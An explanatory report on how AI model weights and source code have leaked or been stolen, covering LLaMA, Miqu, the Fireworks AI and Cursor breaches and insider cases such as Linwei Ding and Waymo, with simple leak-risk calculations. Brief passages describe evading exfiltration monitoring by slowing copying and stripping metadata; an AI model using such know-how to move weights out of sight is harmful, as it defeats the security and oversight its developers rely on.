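Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that the torrent appeared on 4chan on 3 March. The AI researcher Shawn Presser, who published an account under the name shawwn, started downloading it. Rather than wait more than 16 hours for it to finish, he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant, which was a clue to the torrent's origin. LLaMA's four sizes had 118 billion weights in total, or about 236 gigabytes at two bytes each.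 At the 220 megabytes per second that Presser got from Meta's link, the full set would take about 18 minutes to download.

Presser shared the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser took another 90 minutes to copy the files to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads. Sending such large files to thousands of people would normally have cost thousands of dollars.

Meta told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it stood by its approach (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also sent takedown requests, and at least one user's LLaMA project on GitHub went offline. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to restrict the model "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

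Meta disabled the link in the middle of the night and tried to get copies removed, which suggests that it did not want the leak, though some people suspected it did. It may still have thought a leak was likely and accepted the risk.

Presser believed that the leaker was an approved researcher, not a Meta employee. Meta could probably have identified the person by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of links, but it has not publicly named anyone. Somebody may also have stolen the link or the files from the researcher, which would make the case a theft, but a leak from gated access is more likely.

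The first people to try the leaked model thought it was bad. Presser found that Meta's sample program chose words too randomly and did nothing to discourage repetition. After a few changes to these settings, Presser thought the largest LLaMA came close to GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as an online service. Presser estimated that anyone could run the largest LLaMA on a single rented chip for about $2 an hour.

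### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg. They called LLaMA's protections "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They said LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT would refuse.

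The senators had little evidence of serious harm so far. They mentioned automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford University chatbot, built from LLaMA, that its makers had withdrawn because it gave wrong and troubling answers. But it would be hard to trace a fraudulent email to a particular model.

The senators also asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers without receiving the weights. They acknowledged that outsiders can do some kinds of research and testing much more easily with the full model. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an open approach, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

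Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released the weights of its next model, Llama 2, to the public. Businesses could use it for free, but those with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

The leak probably contributed to this decision. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model had surprised Meta's leaders. Researchers and companies sent them messages urging an open release, and the leaders held weekly calls to debate it.

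LeCun had wanted Meta to release its models openly long before the leak, and The New York Times reports that the company's lawyers and policy staff had been resisting. Meta received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA (Meta, 2023), so demand would have been obvious without the leak. The leak therefore seems to have strengthened LeCun's side of an existing argument. It also weakened the case for gated access, since Meta had just tried that and the model had leaked.

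### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face without saying who had made it. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. People who tried it were impressed. VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on one test of emotional understanding.

Users looked for clues to its origin. The request format given on the page was the same as for models from Mistral, a French AI company. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, asked whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Others compared its performance with that of known models. In *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, a Hugging Face user measured its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a sample of text. The result was close to that of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and the user concluded that Miqu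 behaved like a fine-tuned Llama 2.

This was nearly right. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2, so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, in September 2023, so customers could have had the model for at most about four months before it leaked.

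Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than asking Hugging Face to remove the file. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model did at least as well in most tests as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model. In some tests, it beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a service. Mistral may therefore have lost some business, but Mensch stressed that the company had made good progress since training the leaked model.

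Mensch described the leaked copy as "quantised (and watermarked)". Quantising a model means storing each weight less precisely, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper computers. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight but only about 35 gigabytes at four bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds heavily, and the model's answers usually get a little worse. One user soon converted Miqu back to a longer format. That could not restore the lost precision, but it made the model easier to fine-tune, and hobbyists began to do so.

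A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a copy. For example, a developer could make tiny changes to some of the weights, in a different pattern for each customer, and record who received which. If a copy appeared online, the developer could use its pattern to look up the customer. Mensch did not say how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it had led the company to the customer. If every copy had the same watermark, it could only have confirmed that the model was Mistral's.

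A watermark can discourage recipients from leaking a model and help to find the one who did, but it can't stop anybody from copying or running the file. If a customer's employees share one copy, the watermark can identify the customer but not the employee who leaked it. Quantising, fine-tuning or merging a model changes its weights and may make the watermark harder to detect. The download link in the LLaMA torrent worked much like a watermark, but the leaker could have removed it by deleting one file.

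A mark in the weights is also hard to check when a leaked model runs behind a website that shows outsiders only its answers. *TRAP* (2024) proposes a test. The developer searches for an odd-looking prompt that makes its own model give an answer chosen in advance, while other models answer more or less at random. If a suspicious website gives the chosen answer, it is probably running the developer's model.

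### Llama 3.1 405B

In July 2024 the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 series, with 405 billion weights, reached 4chan a day before its official release. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) put the files at about 764 gigabytes, while GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* put them at almost 820. Both figures are probably right, because some programs count a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes instead of a billion, and 764 of those larger gigabytes equal about 820 of the smaller ones.

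It is unclear whether a recipient leaked Llama 3.1 405B. A copy had appeared on Hugging Face and then vanished. In *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM*, NewBeeNLP thought the page's owner had failed to make it private in time, which would make the leak an accident.

Getting the files one day early was of little use. At the download speed that Wallstreetcn reported, about 14 megabytes per second, they would have taken more than 16 hours to arrive. The unquantised weights would also have filled the memory of more than ten H100 chips, so very few people could have run the model that day. Meta published the weights on 23 July, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. The case, like the early leak of Stable Diffusion, is therefore weak evidence of how well a developer can guard a model that it does not intend to release.

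No similarly important leak by an authorised recipient seems to have come to light in 2025 or 2026. Someone offered Mistral's code for sale in September 2026, but Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported that it looked a lot like material leaked in May after a breach. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is also a different case, because outsiders were able to use the model but did not get its weights. A small leak could easily have gone unnoticed among the many models that people upload to Hugging Face.

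### How the number of recipients changes the risk

A developer that shares a model with many people needs all of them to keep it private. Let *q* be the chance that any one recipient leaks the model, and *n* the number of recipients. Each recipient keeps the model private with probability 1 − *q*. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do so is 1 − *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, which gives:

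chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose that *q* is 0.1%, so only one recipient in 1,000 would leak the model.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 4,000 | 98.2% |

If each of *n* recipients has a probability *q* of leaking the model, the chance of a leak is roughly *n* × *q* when there are few recipients, so ten times as many recipients means almost ten times the risk. With more recipients, the risk grows more slowly, because a second leak adds nothing once the model is public.

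A recipient here is anyone who can copy the files. An employee of one customer leaked Miqu, so a developer that counts only its customers may badly underestimate *n*. The risk also accumulates over time. If *q* is 0.1% per year, 100 recipients have a 39% chance of at least one leak within five years.

The formula assumes that recipients act independently, which is rarely true. The same thing may tempt them all, such as sudden public excitement about the model. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such excitement, that each recipient would then have a 1% chance of leaking the model, and that otherwise nobody would leak it. The average *q* is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients is only about 10% instead of 63%, because the leaks would nearly all happen together.

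Adding recipients can also raise *q*. A developer with thousands of applications has less time to check each one, and a leaker may expect to be harder to find among many recipients. If *q* rose to 0.5% as the number of recipients grew to 1,000, the chance of a leak would be 99.3%.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, avoided this risk by not sharing its language model with outsiders. *BloombergGPT* (2023) explains that even limiting access to selected researchers would not guarantee against a leak. Bloomberg sells access to data it has collected over decades, and it worried that people with the model's weights could extract long passages from the financial documents used to train it.

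### Models that recipients kept private

Meta had used a similar application process before LLaMA, apparently without a leak. It announced a language model called OPT-175B in May 2022, and by late July it had received more than 4,500 requests and given access to 668 organisations in 49 countries. Meta (2022) said that its staff checked each application by hand and favoured people with earlier publications and an address at a university or industry laboratory. After LLaMA leaked, a commenter in the same forum discussion said that OPT-175B still had not leaked. One comment is weak evidence, but a leak of such a well-known model would probably have attracted attention.

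The two outcomes do not require very different recipients. With *q* at 0.1%, a group of 668 has a 49% chance of at least one leak, so OPT-175B could have stayed private by luck, while a leak among LLaMA's 4,000 was almost inevitable. (This treats each organisation as one person, and Meta may not yet have approved all 4,000 researchers when LLaMA leaked.)

Stricter vetting and weaker demand may also have helped. At two bytes per weight, the smallest LLaMA takes up 14 gigabytes, and members of 4chan soon reported running it on their own machines. OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes, far too much for a home computer, so a leak would have appealed to far fewer people.

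The developers of GPT-SW3, a language model for Swedish and other Nordic languages, also restricted access at first. They checked applications from Nordic organisations that wanted the weights for research, and later released the weights openly, as *GPT-SW3* (2023) describes. There is no sign that anyone leaked them before then. Few people outside the region would have wanted the model, so its recipients probably had little temptation to leak it.

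The most valuable weights held outside the companies that developed them are probably those on cloud companies' computers. OpenAI's models have run in Microsoft's data centres for years, and Anthropic's in Amazon's and Google's, with no publicly known leak of the weights from any of these hosts. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer gave the same weights to thousands of researchers. There are only a few such hosts, a leak could cost them contracts worth billions of dollars, and their customers normally receive only the model's answers.

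Developers have little reason to announce which customers hold copies of their weights, so nobody can count the arrangements that have not led to a leak. Leaks are much easier to find, which makes gated access look riskier than it is. Mistral's other early customers, for example, seem to have kept their copies private, and Mensch mentioned them only because an employee of one customer leaked the model.

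## Breaches at AI companies and what became of the stolen material

Intruders got into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. The American company runs AI models on its computers for more than 10,000 customers. It mainly offers open-weight models, but customers can also train their own versions there, so it holds weights and data that belong to other companies.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached secrets that some customers stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. These secrets included API keys, which programs use to gain access to online services. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

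A month later, Fireworks AI described a considerably worse breach. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's first bulletin with an update of 9 November. By then, investigators from Unit 42 had found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

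The second intrusion began with a security incident on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, an intruder went through that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the breach included tens of thousands of files. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and saw no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems after 25 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

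Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group. It did not say who was behind the second, or how the group first got the credentials.

The phrase "incomplete models" could mean that the thieves copied only some of a model's files. A copy with missing layers is close to useless, because a language model passes text through all its layers in order. The phrase could also mean that they copied models whose training was unfinished. Developers regularly save such versions, which run normally but give worse answers than the final model.

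A thief may also need only a small file to copy a fine-tuned model. A customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model can often store the changes as an add-on less than a hundredth of the model's size. A thief who has the add-on could download the original model legally.

None of the stolen material is known to have become public by early December 2026. Uber, one of the affected customers, said it had found no misuse of its data, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. But only two months had passed since the first intrusion, while the Cyberpunk 2077 code took about four months to become public and the full code of Grand Theft Auto V took 15.

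### What the thieves did with the keys

Fireworks connected its breaches to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to large language models and sell it, leaving the victim to pay for what the buyers use. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

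A group in this business has little reason to publish weights. If a model is valuable, the group can sell access to it, and publishing it would let those buyers run it for free. If it is an unfinished model that a company was adapting for its own product, few outsiders would want it. The thieves may have copied the weights only because the files were stored near the keys.

The best-documented use of the stolen material involved Cursor, a programming tool that used Fireworks to train and run models. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026), an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The key gave read-only access to a storage area the two companies shared, so the attacker could copy the files but not change them.

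The files were records of work by Cursor's AI programming agents, mostly from 2025. Some contained API keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these keys to get into other services that Cursor relied on, and could see customer-support emails and some of Cursor's source code there. *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that the code was archived and no longer in use, and that customers' code repositories were not affected. It is unclear whether the attacker copied the source code, and no public copy is known.

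On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to plant altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. Rojas (2026) reported in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the copies were available for about 11 hours and that at most 5,000 users received one. The copies tried to install a back door. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the installation would have failed on most computers, partly because of errors in the malicious code, but the extension still sent details about each computer to the attacker.

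Two other customers lost personal data:

- Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks to use. An intruder opened it with Fireworks' valid credentials on 7 October, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and two days before Uber heard about it. State filings count nearly 7,900 affected people, according to Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*. One former driver has sued Fireworks in a proposed class action (Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026)).
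- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, said that intruders had accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, as Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reported.

All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused them all.

The thieves had to use the keys quickly, before their owners cancelled them, whereas weights and source code keep much of their value for months or years. Someone exploited the keys within weeks and did nothing visible with the weights, but that is weak evidence that the weights will stay private.

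### Suno and OpenAI

The Fireworks customers' losses became public quickly, partly because US states require companies to notify people whose personal data has been exposed. Companies may have no such duty when source code or research is stolen, and two other AI companies kept breaches secret for much longer.

Suno, which runs an online service that generates songs from written descriptions, learned in November 2025 that a hacker had broken in. The public learned about the breach in July 2026, when the hacker gave material to 404 Media, a technology news site.

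Suno's source code is not known to be available for public download. A news article can reveal what a program does without giving readers the program, so the case counts as private use. That would change if the hacker or anyone else with a copy posted the code.

A hacker who wants to expose a company may prefer to give the stolen files to a journalist rather than post them on a download site. The journalist can check the material, explain it and leave out personal details. The story may also reach many people who would never open a folder of source code, but the hacker still has the files and could still publish them.

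In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology, and took details from those discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

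The hacker in this breach is known to have taken only details from conversations, so it does not count as a theft of source code or weights. None of those details are known to have been posted. A competitor could still learn from them which methods had worked and which had wasted months of effort.

OpenAI's reason for staying silent, that no customer information was taken, would also apply to some thefts of weights, because a weights file normally contains no list of customers. A company whose weights were stolen would have more reason to call the police, but it could do that without a public announcement.

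### Why a developer can cut off access but can't recall a file

In April 2026, Anthropic offered its new model Claude Mythos only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. A small group of outsiders gained access to the model through a vendor's computer environment. Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had gone any further. They could use Mythos, but there is no sign that they got its weights.

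Each question from such users comes with some proof that they are allowed to ask it, so the developer can stop them by canceling the key or closing the account. The developer can also check its records to see what the intruders asked. Neither measure works against someone who runs a copy of the weights on their own computers, because there is no key to cancel and the developer has no record of the questions.

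An attacker copied files using a key that Cursor had given Fireworks. Cursor cancelled the key, so it no longer worked, but the attacker still had the copies.

Cutting off access has limits too. The developer first has to notice the intruders, which is harder when they use valid credentials, as at Uber. Intruders also keep the answers they have already received. With a model like Mythos, these could include working attacks on other people's software. With enough answers from any model, intruders could train an imitation without taking any files.

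The Mythos incident therefore counts as unauthorised use, not as a theft of weights. Outsiders got in during the month of the launch, which is some evidence that gated access is hard to enforce. The incident is poor evidence that the weights would have leaked, because users of the vendor's environment could query the model but apparently could not download it.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake in March 2026, then sent GitHub a copyright notice to have copies removed. On GitHub, anyone can make a linked copy of a public project, called a fork. The notice named a project in the same family of forks as Anthropic's own public Claude Code project, which contained none of the leaked code. GitHub disabled about 8,100 projects, many of which had nothing to do with the leak. Anthropic said it had not meant to affect so many projects and withdrew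 the notice for all but one project and 96 of its forks.

The notice affected programmers who had copied only what Anthropic wanted them to copy. It also had little effect on the versions rewritten in other programming languages, because copyright protects a program's text but not the ideas behind it.

The leak did limited damage to Anthropic's business because Claude Code is of little use without a model. Someone with the leaked code still had to pay Anthropic for access to Claude or connect the program to another developer's model. Customers already had the finished program on their computers, in a form that is hard but not impossible to read. A leak of Claude's weights would have been much more serious because it would have let people run the model without paying Anthropic.

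| Company | Date | What outsiders got | Published by early December 2026 | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | Details from staff discussions | Nothing known | No known theft of code or weights |
| Suno | By November 2025 | Source code and other material | No known download of the code | Theft, used privately |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | March 2026 | About 500,000 lines of source code | Yes, at once | Accidental leak |
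| Anthropic (Claude Mythos) | April 2026 | Use of the running model | No weights | Unauthorised use |
| Fireworks AI | October 2026 | Keys, customer data and incomplete weights | Nothing known | Theft; keys apparently used privately |
| Cursor | October 2026 | Access to archived source code | Nothing known | Copying of the code unconfirmed |

Mistral is not in the table because the evidence about its May 2026 breach is weaker, though some of its code seems to have leaked afterwards.

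### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a theft of the complete weights of a leading company's best model. The Fireworks breach involved incomplete weights that belonged to the hosting company's customers. The model stolen from NovelAI was complete, but it was a small image generator.

That no such theft has been reported doesn't mean that none has happened. For the public to hear of one, somebody usually has to notice it and then somebody has to talk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company notices the theft of its weights, and a 40% chance that the public then finds out. The public would hear of only 20% of such thefts, so several could take place without any becoming known:

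| Thefts that really happened | Chance that the public has heard of none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 11% |

These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. With these numbers, the lack of reports is fairly good evidence against ten thefts but only weak evidence against one or two. If the thieves were all skilled spies and the public heard of only 5% of their thefts, the chance of hearing about none of ten thefts would be 60%.

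Breaches can also become public late, as those at Suno and OpenAI did. If a company discovered a theft of weights in the summer of 2026, the theft might not be public yet.

Stealing a complete model may be difficult because of its size. A trillion-weight model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic might notice and stop the copying, as Microsoft did when it interrupted Lapsus$. But an intruder who spread the copying over a month would need less than one megabyte per second, which is much easier to hide. An employee may not need to break in at all, as the theft of Google's AI chip files showed.

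It is much less likely that someone has published the weights of a leading secret model without anyone noticing. Miqu's origin came out within days, and a far more capable model would attract even more attention. An obscure copy could still go unnoticed for a while, as Opera's code did.

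## Insiders who took technology to a rival or a new employer

An employee who takes technology to a rival usually has a commercial reason to keep it secret. Suppose a stolen program saves a manufacturer $10 million a year that its competitors still have to spend. The manufacturer can undercut them or keep the money as profit. If it published the program, its competitors would save money too, and competition would soon push prices down. Publishing would also give the program's owner evidence for a lawsuit. An insider who sells to a broker, as Peter Williams did with stolen hacking tools, needs secrecy too, because the buyer wouldn't pay much for something anyone can download.

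### How publication can end a trade secret

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and it is valuable because other people don't generally know it. Widely published information no longer meets the second condition. The thief is still liable for the damage, but the owner may be unable to stop strangers from using what they learned from a public copy. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2020) warns that a company can lose the entire value of a product if it loses control of a trade secret.

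In 1999 a program that could undo the encryption on DVD films spread across the internet, and the industry body that licensed the encryption method got a court order against people who had posted the program. A California appeals court overturned the order in 2004 because the method was by then so widely known that it was probably no longer secret. Source code keeps its copyright after publication, but copyright didn't stop programmers from rewriting Claude Code in other languages.

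A company that has already used stolen technology could therefore benefit from publishing it anonymously and then claiming to have learned it from the public copy. This would be risky, since emails and computer logs might show that the company had it earlier. No insider in the cases below is known to have tried it.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI chips

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains AI models. He began copying documents in May 2022, the month he had a video call with the chairman of a Beijing start-up. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account. The Wire China reported from his trial that this removed the names of authors and folders, which Google's monitoring software would have scanned for.

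Ding copied 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to the government's count in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of them contained trade secrets. These covered the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. There is no indication that he took any model's weights.

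In 2023 Ding founded a company called Zhisuan while still working for Google. That November he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a large computing platform. Publishing Google's documents would have undermined this pitch.

The closest Ding came to publishing anything was in August 2023, when he uploaded a demonstration video that prosecutors said showed Google's technology. He let anyone with the link watch it, and an executive at the investment firm MiraclePlus did so three days later. The video doesn't count as a publication because a person without the link could hardly have found it.

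Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023 it noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, questioned him by video call and closed the case after he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. Later that month an outsider told the company about the presentation he had given in Beijing to attract investors, and investigators then found hundreds more files.

The case counts as "no known use", and the documents probably helped no one. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent them to anybody, or even opened them after uploading them. The judge found that he had never used them to build a product, according to a defence filing described in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that the government's experts thought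 the documents would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process". A defence expert thought it implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of the system from them.

Ding's lawyers also argued that the documents weren't secret enough for legal protection. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, and some of the information was already in public patents. In January 2026 the jury still convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

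On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage charges. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

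On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The sentencing guidelines had suggested at most six months, according to Rosen's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

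### Anthony Levandowski and Waymo

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, now a separate company called Waymo. On 11 December 2015 he installed the software needed to reach Waymo's design files and downloaded more than 14,000 of them to a laptop. The files totaled 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes about lidar, the laser sensors that help a car detect its surroundings. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and that week he wiped the laptop. These details come from a preliminary ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2017).

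Levandowski resigned in January 2016. His new company, Otto, worked on self-driving vehicles. Uber bought Otto in August for about $680 million and put him in charge of Uber's own self-driving project. Waymo grew suspicious after several employees left to join him, and a Google investigator discovered the downloads around October. In December a supplier accidentally emailed a Waymo employee drawings of a circuit board, with the subject "OTTO FILES". Waymo said the board closely resembled its own.

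Searches of Uber's servers had found none of the 14,000 files by May 2017. Judge William Alsup thought this proved little, because Levandowski could have consulted them on his own devices. Alsup wrote that misuse of the files remained an "ever-present danger wholly at [Levandowski's] whim", according to Courthouse News. But he also found that some of the 121 trade secrets Waymo claimed weren't secrets, and that few had been traced to Uber's technology.

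Uber settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. It gave Waymo about $245 million in shares and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information, according to Fortune's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit* (2018).

Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one document, a weekly progress report, and admitted downloading it to benefit himself and Uber. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020 and called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" (Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun the sentence. None of the files is known to have become public. No court settled whether Uber benefited from them, so this case is also best recorded as "no known use".

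### Sinovel's turbines and Micron's memory chips

There is much better evidence that Sinovel used what it took from AMSC. Sinovel owed AMSC $100 million for products it had received and had contracts to buy over $700 million more, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *China’s Sinovel convicted in U.S. of trade-secret theft*. Stealing the software gave it a way to keep building and upgrading turbines without paying AMSC.

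The Justice Department says two Sinovel managers recruited Dejan Karabasevic, head of automation at the AMSC subsidiary. On 7 March 2011 he downloaded the source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. The software helps a turbine stay connected to the grid when the voltage drops.

Prosecutors described the stolen software in only a few turbines, all in Massachusetts. BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case* reports that AMSC alleged in Chinese courts that Sinovel had put it in more than 1,000. Even use on that scale would not have required publishing the code, because the turbines needed only the compiled program.

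The American chipmaker Micron lost designs for DRAM, a computer's working memory. Several of its employees in Taiwan moved to a local manufacturer, UMC, which had agreed to develop DRAM technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. US prosecutors said in 2018 that one of these employees had taken more than 900 confidential files and kept them on USB drives and in a personal cloud account.

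UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. It admitted that its employees had used Micron's information while working on a joint project with Fujian Jinhua. Jinhua fought the charges, and a judge acquitted it in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved their case.

Micron's files are not known to have appeared online. But prosecutors alleged that UMC and Jinhua had applied for patents containing information that was the same as, or very similar to, some of Micron's secrets. Patent offices publish applications, so part of the technology may have become public this way. Companies usually have a commercial reason to keep stolen technology secret, but a patent applicant discloses an invention in return for the right to stop others from using it. This works for a chip design but would be a strange way to exploit stolen source code or model weights, whose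 value is mostly in having the complete file.

### Source code from Goldman Sachs and IBM

Sergey Aleynikov was about to join Teza Technologies, a new trading company in Chicago, when he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of Goldman Sachs's code in June 2009. He downloaded it at home, and in July he took part of it to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive for meetings with Teza. The FBI arrested him when he flew back. Nobody has shown that Teza received or used the code.

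High-speed trading code is an extreme example of technology that loses value when others have it. If many firms run the same strategy, they compete for the same small price differences, and a rival that knows how a program reacts may be able to trade against it. Aleynikov's new employer would have had as little reason as Goldman to publish the code.

An insider also stole source code from IBM. In January 2018 a US court sentenced him, a Chinese software developer, to five years in prison for stealing the code to give to a Chinese government agency, according to Solar Daily. He had offered it to undercover FBI agents. No public copy is known.

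| Owner | Taken | Material | Who used it | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | June 2009 | Over 500,000 lines of code | Nobody, so far as is known | No known publication |
| AMSC | March 2011 | Turbine control code | Sinovel | No known publication |
| IBM | By 2015 | Source code | Offered to undercover agents | No known publication |
| Waymo | December 2015 | Over 14,000 files | Use by Uber not proved | No known publication |
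| Micron | By 2016 | Over 900 files, according to prosecutors | UMC | Possibly in part, through patents |
| Google | May 2022 to April 2023 | 1,255 documents | Nobody, so far as is known | No known publication |

### Lawsuits between AI companies

Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies increasingly sue over trade secrets because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for their technology. Most of the claims described below are allegations.

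In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it also sued OpenAI, alleging that another engineer had taken source code. A federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI's complaint gave too little reason to think that OpenAI had knowingly received or used secrets from people who had left xAI, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The decision did not settle what the engineers had copied.

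In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware business and two former Apple employees in a dispute over consumer devices, alleging a coordinated scheme to use Apple's secrets (Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*).

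OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of stealing trade secrets and intimidating workers who might leave. Apple denies this. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). If both companies' figures are correct, Apple has accused 13 of those 400 people, or about 3%.

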